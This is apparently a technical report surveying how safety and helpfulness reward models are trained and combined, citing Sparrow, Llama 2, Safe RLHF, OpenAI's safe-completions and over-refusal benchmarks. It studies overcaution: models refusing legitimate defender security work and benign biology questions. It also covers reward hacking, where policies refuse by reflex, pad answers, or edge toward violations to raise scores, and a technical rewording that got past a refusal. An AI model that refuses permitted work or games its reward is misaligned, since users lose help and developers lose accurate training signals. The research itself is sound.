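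A reward model trained on these pairs can learn to reward incompetence, or to score one harmful reply above another without learning that both should receive failing scores.

Chehbouni and colleagues trained three older language models with direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, to see what a policy would learn. They tested the results on XSTest, which contains harmful requests and innocent ones that resemble them. GPT-2 Large refused almost nothing after training on the helpfulness half alone. After training on both halves, it refused 61% of the harmful requests and 34% of the innocent ones. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of its outputs, up from 0.1%. It was often in replies saying that the model did not understand the question, so some of the model's apparent safety was confusion.

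These flaws have spread widely. By the time of the audit, other papers had cited Anthropic's work more than 1,000 times, and developers had trained over 200 public models on the dataset. Of 100 prominent papers that cited the work, fewer than half were about safety. Most used the dataset as a general test of preference training or cited the work as background. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) still uses the dataset to train a Qwen3 model, with separate reward models for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour.

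### Sparrow's preferences and rules

DeepMind built Sparrow to answer questions in conversation using a search engine. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022) describes two reward models for Sparrow, both fine-tuned from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model.

The preference model learned from about 73,000 comparisons, of which 23,412 came from GopherCite. In the newer comparisons, raters usually chose among four replies, some of them shown with a passage from the web. The main part of the loss extends the Bradley–Terry formula to any number of replies:

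loss = −log [exp(r_chosen) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + … + exp(rₙ))]

The team added a random reply from another conversation to each comparison so that the model would learn to give off-topic replies low scores. Raters could also mark every reply as bad, in which case the loss treated an imaginary reply with a score of 0 as the winner. The loss is 1.86 if two bad replies each score 1 and 0.55 if each scores −1. Training therefore pushes the scores of bad replies below zero, which gives the scale a rough zero point.

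The rule model learned from participants' judgments about 23 rules. Each participant saw one rule, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening", tried to make Sparrow break it, and then judged whether it had. The team reduced the five-point answers to yes or no and dropped the unsure ones. Participants produced 14,576 of these conversations, and the team used 70% for training. They trained the model with the ordinary classification loss for pointwise labels. Given a conversation and a rule, it estimates the probability that Sparrow broke the rule at any point.

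Collecting safety labels can distress the people who do it, which is rarely a problem with helpfulness labels. When DeepMind trained Sparrow, it limited the data on upsetting subjects and let participants skip them. It collected 4,302 ratings for the rule against claiming to have feelings but only 284 for the rule against sexual aggression. Sparrow showed no improvement on several rules, including those against stereotypes and insults, and Glaese and colleagues suspect that the smaller amount of data is one reason.

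### DeepSeek-R1's two reward models

DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers. Programs can check its answers to mathematics and coding problems, but DeepSeek used two reward models for more general requests. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs of responses. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged each pair four times with the responses in random order. The team kept a pair only if the average difference in score was more than 1 point, and it balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected responses so that the reward model would not learn to favour long answers.

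The safety model learned from 106,000 prompts, each with a response labelled safe or unsafe under written guidelines. *DeepSeek-R1* contrasts this pointwise training with the pairwise loss for helpfulness. DeepSeek has also described both models as trained on ranked responses, so it may also have used comparisons for safety at some stage.

The helpfulness model scores only the final answer, to avoid interfering with the reasoning. The safety model also scores the reasoning, because harmful content can appear there even if the final answer is a refusal. Each general request belongs to one dataset and receives only that dataset's reward, which is helpfulness for ordinary questions and safety for dangerous ones.

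### Two answers in opposite orders

One of the examples in *Distributional Preference Learning* is a request for a Wikipedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. One reply apologises and declines, while the other supplies the article. Suppose a helpfulness model and a harmlessness model give these invented scores:

| Reward model | Article | Refusal | Predicted chance that a labeller prefers the article |
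|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 2 | 0 | 88% |
| Harmlessness | −1 | 1 | 12% |

If a labeller who was asked to judge harm prefers the refusal, the harmlessness model has a loss of 0.13 and the helpfulness model has a loss of 2.13. Both models may still be predicting their own labellers' choices correctly, because the labellers answered different questions. The text of the two replies doesn't indicate whether a score should measure harmlessness or helpfulness.

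If the user had asked how factories make stop signs, there would be no good reason for the rankings to differ, and a harmlessness model that still scored the refusal higher would be wrong. Much of Anthropic's helpfulness data consists of harmless requests like this, so some of the harmlessness model's below-chance score on that data must come from how the team collected it rather than from a real conflict between the two goals.

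The three projects suggest six differences between the two kinds of reward model:

| | Safety | Long-form helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Attempts to provoke harm | Ordinary questions |
| Question for the labeller | Is it harmful, or which is more harmful? | Which answer is better? |
| Label | Often a verdict on one response | Usually a comparison |
| Outside evidence | Seldom needed | Often needed |
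| Scale | A line between safe and unsafe | No obvious upper limit |
| What decides the score | The worst sentence | The whole text |

All six have exceptions, and some are matters of habit more than necessity.

### Where the prompts come from

Anthropic's helpfulness conversations were often about cooking, history or holidays, while the red-teaming conversations concerned subjects such as theft, drugs and racist language. When Chehbouni and colleagues sorted both sets by topic, the only topic the sets shared was the routine language of talking to an assistant. Bai and colleagues could detect red-teaming prompts without training on any, by measuring how far a prompt's internal representation in the language model lay from those of the helpfulness prompts. Given one prompt of each kind, this method ranked the red-teaming prompt as farther from the helpfulness prompts about 85% of the time.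 Adding ten examples of harmful prompts raised this to 94%.

Separating the red-teaming and helpfulness data this cleanly lets a model use the subject of a request as a shortcut for deciding whether to refuse. The words "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the red-teaming half, and "old" and "young" in the helpfulness half. In the audit, GPT-2 Large trained on both halves refused 92% of innocent prompts that mentioned African Americans but only 20% of those about older people. Toxicity classifiers trained on online comments had shown the same weakness.

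Chehbouni and colleagues then removed every conversation whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms. GPT-2's refusals of innocent requests on XSTest fell from 34% to 23%, but its refusals of harmful requests also fell, from 61% to 49%, so part of the change may come from weaker safety training overall. Pythia, another of the three models, refused slightly more innocent requests after the filtering.

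Helpfulness and harmlessness labels can also come from the same prompts. In *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), as in BeaverTails, annotators compared the same pairs of answers on both standards, so the subject of a request does not by itself indicate which standard applies. However, language models wrote most of the prompts to cover 19 kinds of harm, from insults to cybercrime. The helpfulness labels therefore mostly record how well an answer serves a risky request, and they are of little use for judging ordinary explanations. *HelpSteer3-Preference*, from NVIDIA, emphasizes ordinary helpfulness instead, with more than 40,000 human comparisons on subjects such as science and coding.

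### What the labeller has to decide

Anthropic's helpfulness workers had to weigh quality, completeness and accuracy together, while its red-teaming workers considered only harm. The evidence doesn't show that the narrower question is easier to agree on. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), labellers agreed on 69.0% of helpfulness comparisons and 66.5% of safety comparisons. Agreement fell to 61.7% when they gave one overall preference instead, so asking about the two goals separately made the labels more consistent. The large advantage for safety in BeaverTails was in yes-or-no verdicts, not comparisons.

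Preference data depends on who the annotators are as well as what they are asked. *What's In My Human Feedback?* analysed seven preference datasets to find out which features of a response predict people's choices. Reddit users liked jokes and informal language, while the annotators of Anthropic's dataset disliked them. Users of LMArena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers, tended to vote against refusals. A reward model trained on such votes would learn to score refusals lower, which is the wrong lesson for safety, even though nobody had asked the voters about harm.

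### Comparisons and verdicts

DeepSeek used comparisons for helpfulness and verdicts for safety, but either kind of label can be used for either subject. Anthropic used comparisons for both, as does *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), whose training data includes about 16,000 safety pairs. Google's LaMDA chatbot relied on ratings of individual replies for both quality and safety. Several of Sparrow's yes-or-no rules cover aspects of helpfulness, such as whether a reply stays on topic, makes sense and avoids repeating itself.

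There is still a good argument for verdicts in safety, which is that Anthropic's workers often had to choose between two harmful replies. Ji and colleagues address this in PKU-SafeRLHF with a cost model, a reward model in reverse that gives higher scores to more harmful answers. They add verdicts to the usual pairwise loss:

loss = −log σ(C(worse) − C(better)) − log σ(s₁ · C(worse)) − log σ(s₂ · C(better))

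C is the cost, "worse" means more harmful, and each s is 1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a harmless one. Suppose both answers are harmful and the model ranks them correctly, giving the worse one a cost of 1 and the other a cost of −1. The second cost is on the safe side of zero, so the last term adds 1.31 to the loss and training raises that cost. When people graded answers for safety, their boundary between safe and unsafe matched a cost of about zero, so the cost could be used to classify answers as well as rank them.

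For long answers, it could also help to record whether either answer in a pair is acceptable, since both explanations may be badly wrong. Sparrow collects this information by letting raters reject every reply, and GopherCite uses it in a classification loss.

### Evidence from outside the answer

Bai and colleagues tested their reward models on a set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The best model chose correctly 86% of the time. In all three of its confident mistakes, it scored a thorough but misleading answer higher than an honest admission of ignorance. The worst was an answer about an election that gave the wrong number of electors.

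Anthropic's workers were not shown sources, but Sparrow's raters could read the passages behind its claims. They judged 78% of its answers with evidence to be plausible and supported, although Glaese and colleagues warn that raters often lacked the knowledge to make this judgment. DeepSeek gave its judge, DeepSeek-V3, no sources. It prompted the model to write its own answer and look for mistakes by comparison, so the labels were limited by what the model already knew.

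Raters can usually recognise a threat or a slur without looking anything up, but some safety judgments are harder. Anthropic's workers, for example, could not tell working bomb instructions from useless ones. DeepMind avoided some of this problem through the wording of its rules. A rater can decide whether Sparrow broke the rule "Do not offer financial advice" without knowing whether the advice was good. This makes the labels consistent and easy to produce, but it also means that sensible advice counts as a violation.

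Supporting an answer with evidence can also conflict with a safety rule. Sparrow often found convincing web pages to support medical advice, financial advice or stereotypes. Its developers suspect this partly explains why it kept breaking some of the rules on these subjects. A rater asked only whether a source supports an answer might approve a reply that a rater applying the rule would reject.

### A threshold and an open-ended scale

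A policy can earn a very good harmlessness score just by refusing, so one of Bai and colleagues' early policies reached the top of the range of harmlessness scores in the training comparisons while its helpfulness scores were still in the ordinary part of their range. The policy had learned to recommend therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

Helpfulness offered more room for improvement, but Anthropic's final reward model became less reliable at choosing between answers as they improved. It chose the preferred reply in 74% of comparisons from the early assistant, 70% of those from best-of-n sampling and 67% of those from assistants trained with reinforcement learning.

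*Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) found that its safety reward model became less accurate when the training data included pairs in which both answers were safe or both were unsafe, so the team kept only the 51,166 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF with one safe and one unsafe answer. This is better evidence that small differences in safety are hard to label than that safety works like a threshold, with no small differences to label. Close comparisons are noisy for any quality. DeepSeek discarded close helpfulness pairs, and Anthropic dropped the weakest preferences from both of its datasets.

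Ji and colleagues divided harmful answers into three levels. Minor harm is brief, and a person can recover from it without help. Moderate harm usually involves breaking the law and requires professionals or the government to intervene. Severe harm has lasting consequences for whole groups. A classifier trained on these labels separated safe from unsafe answers with 93% accuracy and identified the severity level with 85% accuracy. But it recognised only 47% of minor cases, so a reward based on severity would be least reliable near the boundary between safe and unsafe answers.

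Safe replies also differ in quality. Bai and colleagues wanted their assistant to act like a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request was harmful and trying to dissuade the user. But the reward model's training data contained few such sophisticated replies after the opening turn, because each red-teaming conversation continued from the more harmful reply. The apparent ceiling on harmlessness therefore came partly from how they had collected the comparisons. As a stopgap, they used a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, and recommended that other developers have workers choose the best reply instead of the worst.

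### One bad sentence

Sparrow's rule model counts a violation anywhere in the conversation, even a single threat in an otherwise good answer. This makes long answers riskier. If every sentence had an independent 1% chance of breaking a rule, a 20-sentence answer would be clean 82% of the time and a 50-sentence answer 61%. Real sentences are not independent, since a model that begins to give dangerous instructions will probably continue, but longer answers still offer more opportunities for harm.

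A developer can lose this strictness when combining scores. To choose among several replies, Sparrow uses

score = σ(r − average r) × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

where r is the preference score and pᵢ is the estimated probability that the reply follows rule i. Suppose the formula includes all 23 rules, and a reply almost certainly breaks one of them, with a probability of 0.01, but certainly follows the others. The rule part of the score falls only from 1 to 0.82. A preference score 0.45 points above average is enough to make up for this, so the reply would tie with an average one that breaks no rules. Raters would be expected to prefer a reply with that advantage only 61% of the time. The rule model's verdict is strict, but the average over many rules makes it cheap to break one.

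Completeness depends on the whole text, because no single sentence can show that an explanation covers everything it should. For accuracy, however, one false claim, such as a wrong dose, can matter more than all the rest, even though it would lower the factual precision of a 50-claim answer by only 2 percentage points. Fine-Grained RLHF can penalise the sentence where the error occurs, but the size of the penalty still has to reflect how much damage the error could do.

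## Training one model for both safety and helpfulness

An assistant has to score well on both kinds of reward, and developers often find that raising one lowers the other. Some of this conflict is unavoidable when the definition of helpfulness ignores harm, as it does in BeaverTails. Some remains even when helpfulness is judged only on legitimate requests, because a detailed answer about explosives or computer viruses can help a criminal as much as an honest user.

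Most requests involve no conflict between safety and helpfulness. If learning both goals makes a reward model worse at judging ordinary answers, the cause is probably its training data or its limited capacity.

### What small models lose from learning both

Tanwar and Atanasova studied this loss by training 54 reward models from six language models with 124 million to 1.7 billion parameters. They trained each language model on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, its harmlessness comparisons, and both together, repeating every run with three random seeds.

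Among test items that at least one of the two single-goal models judged correctly, the mixed models also judged 62% correctly on harmlessness tasks and 57% on helpfulness tasks.

These figures make the loss look larger than it is. The mixed model has to match whichever specialist was right on each item, which neither specialist could do alone. A model that guessed at random would keep about half of the successes on any test with two responses to choose from. The scores on individual tests are more informative:

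| Test | Helpfulness data only | Harmlessness data only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent requests that look dangerous (XSTest) | 91.4% | 5.8% | 63.9% |
| Harmful requests (XSTest) | 11.5% | 98.7% | 86.1% |
| Dangerous requests (RewardBench) | 0.2% | 95.8% | 41.6% |
| Easy instruction-following | 87.4% | 17.8% | 88.4% |
| Instruction-following with decoys | 23.5% | 74.3% | 21.4% |

Each specialist averages about 52% over the two XSTest rows, little better than guessing, while the mixed model averages 75%. Mixing therefore improved the model's ability to tell harmful requests from innocent ones. The clearest loss is on RewardBench's dangerous requests, where the mixed model scored the refusal higher less than half the time.

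In the last row, one response follows the instruction and the other is a decoy that answers a similar instruction. The harmlessness-trained models beat the helpfulness-trained ones on all four adversarial tests of this general kind. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that harmlessness training makes a reward model more robust to deceptive answers.

The harmlessness-trained models may instead do better on the decoys because they learned to dislike features such as detail and polish, without understanding the instruction any better. The helpfulness-trained models score far below chance, probably because they learned to reward those features, which the decoys also have. A dislike of them would also explain why the harmlessness-trained models did badly on easy pairs. When the researchers switched off the 10% of neurons most active in the harmlessness-trained models, accuracy rose by 18 points on the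 easy pairs and fell by 12 on the decoys, as this explanation would predict. Both kinds of model were poor at detecting factual errors, so they seem to have learned little about accuracy from either half of Anthropic's data.

### Competition for the same neurons

The researchers also looked for the neurons that mattered most to each goal. About half of the combined set was common to the helpfulness and harmlessness specialists, compared with 30% expected by chance. Switching off the shared neurons in a mixed model lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks. Switching off the neurons specific to one goal never lowered accuracy by more than 1.2 points. With this much overlap, the shared group is about twice as large as either of the other groups, but that difference is too small to explain the whole effect.

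In a further test, the researchers copied the activity of the shared neurons from each specialist into the mixed model. They scored each task 1 if the two specialists' activity changed the mixed model's accuracy in the same direction and −1 if in opposite directions. The average score was −0.5 on harmlessness tasks, compared with 0.38 for randomly chosen neurons, and −0.04 on helpfulness tasks, compared with 0.09. The two goals therefore seem to compete for the same neurons mainly when the model judges safety.

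If capacity is the problem, larger models should lose less from mixing. The table compares accuracy on unseen comparisons from Anthropic's data:

| Starting model | Parameters | Average of the two specialists | Mixed model | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 135 million | 70.5% | 64.4% | 6.1 |
| SmolLM2 | 360 million | 72.5% | 68.5% | 4.0 |
| SmolLM2 | 1.7 billion | 74.1% | 73.2% | 1.0 |
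| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 69.7% | 64.9% | 4.8 |
| GPT-2 medium | 355 million | 71.7% | 68.2% | 3.5 |
| GPT-2 large | 774 million | 70.6% | 64.7% | 5.9 |

The loss nearly disappears in the largest SmolLM2 model. GPT-2 shows no steady trend, but the mixed version of GPT-2 large varied much more between random seeds than any other model, so its row is the least reliable. Bai and colleagues found in 2022, with models of up to 52 billion parameters, that larger reward models handled the mixture better. Together these results suggest that much of the loss comes from using small models. The reward models that leading developers use are probably far larger than any in this experiment.

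### Do the best reward models have to specialise?

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RMB*, tested 19 reward models and LLM judges on 37 kinds of helpfulness task and 12 kinds of harm. The prompts came from real users, and GPT-4 graded the responses. In the pairwise test, a model had to pick the better of two responses. In the harder best-of-n test, it had to rank one response above every weaker one in a list. Four of the models show the range of results:

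| Model | Helpfulness, pairs | Harmlessness, pairs | Helpfulness, best-of-n | Harmlessness, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.8% | 76.4% | 70.5% | 51.8% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 81.8% | 69.3% | 67.9% | 54.3% |
| Starling-RM-34B | 77.4% | 79.5% | 60.4% | 67.4% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 81.4% | 63.9% | 68.2% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first on both helpfulness tests but only twelfth on best-of-n harmlessness. Starling, a reward model trained on rankings of several responses, was strong on harmlessness but middling on helpfulness. Zhou and colleagues ranked the ten best models separately on the two goals and found a correlation of −0.57 between the rankings. They concluded that it is hard for a reward model to be competitive at both.

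However, selecting only the ten best models can by itself create a negative correlation between the two scores. Models are ranked by their average score, so one that is weak on harmlessness reaches the top ten only if it is strong on helpfulness. Across all 19 models, the pairwise scores for the two goals have a correlation of +0.70, so models that judge one better tend to judge the other better. GPT-4o ranked first on harmlessness in both tests and was close to the leaders on pairwise helpfulness.

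Some of the low harmlessness scores may result from the models' safety training rather than poor judgment. Zhou and colleagues report that this training sometimes led general language models to give a neutral verdict on harmful material. Such a model may be able to identify the worse response but still give a neutral verdict.

### Llama 2 and the safety gate

Even if a reward model assesses both safety and helpfulness well, combining them into one score fixes how much risk of harm is acceptable in a useful answer. Developers can instead keep two separate scores and decide how to weigh them. Meta did this for Llama 2-Chat, a family of chatbots it released in 2023.

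Meta's annotators compared responses for helpfulness and for safety under separate guidelines, and the company trained a reward model for each. The reward in reinforcement learning was

R = R(safety), if the prompt is tagged as risky or R(safety) is below 0.15
R = R(helpfulness), otherwise

Once the rule switches to the safety score, helpfulness cannot make up for a dangerous answer. At the threshold of 0.15, 89% of the responses that the rule flagged in Meta's safety test set were unsafe, but it caught only 55% of the unsafe ones, so the tags on prompts mattered a great deal. Before using the reward, Meta reversed the sigmoid and rescaled the results, partly to keep them in balance with the KL penalty.

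The helpfulness model has no influence when a prompt is tagged, so only the safety model can distinguish a curt refusal from a reply that explains the danger and suggests something better. Meta drew one-tenth of the safety model's training data from helpfulness comparisons, and found that this particularly improved the model's accuracy when both responses were safe.

Meta argued for separate models because a single one would have to learn both which response is better and which prompts are adversarial. Its results give this only modest support. On Meta's safety comparisons, the safety model chose correctly 64.5% of the time, and the helpfulness model, whose training data included some safety comparisons, did so 62.8% of the time. On pairs where annotators had called one response significantly better, the figures were 94.3% and 89.9%. The safety model was less accurate on helpfulness, however,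 at 56.2% compared with 63.2%. With separate scores, a developer can also change the threshold without retraining either model.

### A weight that changes during training

*Safe RLHF* also trains two models, but treats safety as a limit that the policy has to respect. The helpfulness model gives a reward R. The cost model, trained with the loss that Ji and colleagues used for PKU-SafeRLHF, gives a cost C that is above zero for harmful answers. The goal is to

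maximise the average of R, while keeping (average of C) + d ≤ 0

where d is a safety margin. It was 0 in the first of three rounds of training and 3 in the other two, so the average cost then had to be −3 or lower. The method enforces the limit with a Lagrange multiplier λ, a weight on the cost that training keeps adjusting. In effect, the policy receives

reward = (R − λC) / (1 + λ)

and λ changes according to

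log λ(new) = log λ(old) + α · λ(old) · (average of C + d)

where α sets the speed of adjustment. Suppose λ is 1, α is 0.04 and the average cost is 2 above the limit. The next value of λ is 1.08, so harm counts for slightly more. If the average cost were 2 below the limit, λ would fall to 0.92 and the policy could pursue helpfulness more freely.

The Peking University researchers applied this to Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model. Before the second and third rounds, they attacked the current model and added the prompts that exposed weaknesses. On their test prompts, the share of responses that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.1% to 2.5%. Based on the final human ratings, people would prefer the new model to Alpaca about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness. Alpaca was weak on both counts, which left plenty of room to improve one without sacrificing the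 other.

In a harder test, the team replaced λ with a fixed weight, trying seven values from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved either safety or helpfulness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 worked better, but GPT-4, acting as judge, still rated the results below those of the adjustable weight. In principle, a fixed weight equal to the final λ should favour the same policy, so the advantage must come either from adjusting the weight during training or from none of the seven values being close enough to the final λ.

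The team also tested replacing the cost model with the output of a plain safety classifier, and harmlessness improved much less. Unlike a classifier, the cost model can reward a policy for making a harmful answer less harmful.

The method's main weakness is that it limits only the average cost. Nine responses with a cost of −5 and one with a cost of 10 average −3.5, which satisfies a limit of −3 even though one response is very harmful. The researchers would have preferred a limit on every response, but considered it too hard to enforce with reinforcement learning.

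### Rewarding helpfulness within safety limits

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method OpenAI used for GPT-5. Its earlier models had learned to decide whether a request was acceptable and then either comply fully or refuse. The team illustrates the problem with this approach using two prompts that ask for the same technical details about igniting a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model treated the first as an engineering calculation and gave full specifications, but it refused the second, which opened by asking how to light the charge. A user could therefore get the information by wording the request more technically.

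Safe-completion training scores the response instead. One reward model gives a safety score s between 0 and 1, where 1 means full compliance with OpenAI's policy, 0 means a severe or definite violation, and values in between mean a minor or borderline one. Another gives a helpfulness score h, also between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

r = h × s

The model gets no reward for a dangerous answer, however useful, and little for a safe answer that is useless. A response can score high on helpfulness either by doing what the user asked or by helping indirectly, which means explaining a refusal clearly and offering relevant alternatives. For example, GPT-5's reply to the first pyrotechnics prompt withheld the specifications, pointed to the fire-safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered to draft a list of questions for suppliers.

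OpenAI also rewrote its policy on wrongdoing. Under the old version, the model refused anything that resembled a request for instructions. Under the new one, it should refuse only if the response would make a harmful act materially easier, so it can give a broad overview of how car thieves work but not a detailed guide. The one exception is that it should refuse a user who announces a plan to hurt someone, even if the information is harmless.

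Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They sampled four responses to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The version trained with safe completions was safer on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe on the rest. They also report that its remaining violations were less severe and that it was substantially more helpful. A comparison of o3 with GPT-5 gave similar results, though those models differ in many other ways.

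The gain in helpfulness may come partly from how the team measured it, since they averaged helpfulness only over responses graded as safe. This sensibly gives no credit for dangerous detail, but it also excludes the refusal-trained model's fullest answers to dual-use questions while keeping its refusals in the average.

Other researchers have tried to make safe replies more useful than a bare refusal. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work on training models to give explanations and safer alternatives. Its method keeps the refusal and shapes the rest of the reply while the model is answering, so it needs no new reward.

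### One question, three answers

Suppose a user asks how thieves steal cars with keyless entry. The model might write a step-by-step guide, an overview with advice on protecting a car, or a bare refusal. The table shows invented scores for each answer and different ways of combining them. The weighted sum uses weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, and the gate uses Llama 2's threshold. The winning answer under each method is in bold.

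| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Weighted sum | Gate, prompt tagged | Gate, prompt not tagged | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step guide | 1.0 | 0.2 | **0.76** | 0.2 | **1.0** | 0.20 |
| Overview with advice | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.9 | 0.6 | **0.54** |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.37 | **1.0** | 0.1 | 0.10 |

The product ranks the overview first. The weighted sum ranks the guide first because its helpfulness outweighs its harm. The gate ranks the refusal first if someone has tagged the prompt. Otherwise it ranks the guide first, because the guide's safety score is just above 0.15.

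The weighted sum ranks the overview first when the weight on helpfulness is between about 0.17 and 0.64. Using a Lagrange multiplier, λ, automates the search for such a weight. The weight of 0.7 corresponds to a λ of 0.43. If answers like the guide pushed the average cost over the limit, λ would rise. The overview would rank first once λ passed 0.57, and the refusal would rank first once λ passed 5. OpenAI's earlier rule-based rewards were also a weighted sum, with weights fitted to known rankings.

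Some compromises, however, would not score highest at any weight. If the overview scored only 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.6 for safety, the guide would score higher at any helpfulness weight above 0.44, and the refusal would score higher at any helpfulness weight below 0.5. Multiplying the two scores would still rank the overview first, with a product of 0.30.

The product also has a weakness, which matters most for long answers. Adding a paragraph can raise the reward even when it lowers safety, if it raises helpfulness by a large enough proportion. If extra detail took the overview's helpfulness from 0.6 to 0.72 and its safety from 0.9 to 0.8, the reward would rise from 0.54 to 0.58. The policy can therefore increase its reward by moving towards a violation, as long as this lowers the safety score only slightly. A developer could prevent this by combining the methods, for example by giving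 zero reward to any answer whose safety score falls below a high threshold.

### When the long answer is advice

*AdvisorQA* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) measured both safety and helpfulness on long text. Its dataset contains 10,350 requests for personal advice from Reddit, each with about nine answers ranked by upvotes. Strict definitions of long-form question answering exclude personal advice, so the results may not apply to factual explanations. But advice shows the conflict between safety and helpfulness well, because a tip can be practical and popular but unethical.

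For helpfulness, they trained a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters on the rankings. It used the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to ranked lists. The probability of a whole ranking is the probability that the top answer beats all the others, multiplied by the probability that the second beats all those below it, and so on:

P(ranking) = Πₖ [exp(hₖ) / (exp(hₖ) + exp(hₖ₊₁) + … + exp(h_K))]

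where hₖ is the score of the answer in place k and K is the number of answers. The best version picked the top answer over the runner-up 57.5% of the time, compared with 54% for GPT-4 and 67% for people. For harmlessness, they used a separate classifier trained on advice from the same forum and from a sister forum that accepts only unethical tips.

Kim and colleagues then trained Llama 2 and Mistral models with 7 billion parameters. Imitating the Reddit answers made both models more helpful but less safe. Reinforcement learning against the helpfulness model increased both effects. Direct preference optimisation on the ranked answers also raised helpfulness but recovered most of the lost safety. Human judges thought the two methods had improved the advice equally.

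The training data explains much of this. Kim and colleagues deliberately took 1,350 of the 9,350 training threads from the unethical forum, where users upvote tips for being effective. Nothing in those votes trains a reward model to score a tip lower for being dishonest. In cases where the reward model disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers found that it put more weight on empathy, practicality and creativity, while GPT-4 put more on ethics and clarity. Reinforcement learning let the policy search for anything the reward model would score highly, including new kinds of bad advice. Direct preference optimisation kept the policy closer to the Reddit answers, most of which were safe.

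Kim and colleagues used the harmlessness classifier only to test the policies, so their experiment shows what happens when a reward for long answers doesn't account for harm. It doesn't show whether combining the two scores with a gate or a product would have kept the advice both useful and safe. In their tests of existing models, OpenAI's GPT models became safer as they became more helpful, which suggests that the two qualities can improve together. Flan-T5, a Google model family without safety controls, became less safe as its advice improved.

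## How models exploit each kind of reward

Reinforcement learning raises a policy's score in whatever way is easiest, which may not be what the developers intended. The easiest way to score well on a safety reward is to refuse, while the easiest way to raise a holistic helpfulness reward is usually to write more. However, rewarding accuracy in long factual answers can also teach a model to say very little.

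### Refusing too much

A reward that checks only for harm can lead to over-refusal, as it did with the Qwen model whose only reward came from a guard model. Developers measure over-refusal by writing prompts that sound sensitive but are fine to answer, then counting how many the model declines. They also need to test the model on harmful requests, because a model that answers everything would get a perfect score on the over-refusal test.

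Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives results for both tests, each covering 16 policy areas in seven languages. Developers can use the models through the API without a system prompt, while Anthropic's chat site, claude.ai, adds one that includes safety instructions.

| Model | Harmful requests handled safely (API) | Benign requests refused (API) | Harmful requests handled safely (claude.ai) | Benign requests refused (claude.ai) |
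|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 0% | 99.53% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 0.09% | 98.54% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 0.59% | 99.20% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 0.01% | 99.54% | 0.59% |

The system prompt made Fable 5.1 almost 5 points safer and increased needless refusals by a third of a point. Fable 5 did well on both tests, so safer models did not always refuse more. In 2024, an OpenAI model trained on human safety comparisons refused 15% of innocent requests, though that test used different prompts.

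Anthropic ran these tests without the classifiers that screen conversations in the released product, so users may see more refusals than the table suggests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that when one outside tester ran Fable 5 on a general index, the system passed about 8% of the tasks to an older model. Another tester recorded refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. Anthropic expects Fable 5.1's classifiers to block fewer legitimate requests than Fable 5's did at launch, but still to block some.

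The choice of prompts matters just as much. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave each model 12 benign biology prompts five times. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7%. The models are older, the prompt set is tiny, and a filter may have produced some of the refusals. Framing also changed refusal rates. Across the whole test, which included riskier prompts, Amazon's Nova Pro refused 0.6% of the time under the standard framing and 86.7% under another.

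*AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) avoids the problem of invented prompts by analysing 2,390 real exchanges from a competition in which students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but 12.2% were refused outright. The refusal rate was 43.8% for securing a system and 34.3% for analysing malware, but zero for reading logs, which involves little attack vocabulary. Requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" were 2.72 times as likely to be refused, even when the students explained that they were defenders. Small models trained on Anthropic's red-teaming data had similarly used the subject of a request as a shortcut.

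A model that gets better at refusing attackers can still refuse more requests from defenders. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in cyber-related coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. None of these tests separates the effect of the safety reward from that of the rest of training, so they are evidence that over-refusal persists in some fields but not that a reward model causes it.

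A refusal also doesn't guarantee safety. Most of Fable 5.1's shortfall on the API came from requests about illegal drugs, where it tended to decline the explicit request and then give related practical details. In one case, it withheld an injection dose but described in detail how to inject more safely. Anthropic's grading is deliberately strict, and many of these replies discouraged drug use. Claude Opus 5 had a similar tendency. Anthropic found its replies longer and more detailed than desirable in some harm-reduction conversations.

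### Writing too much

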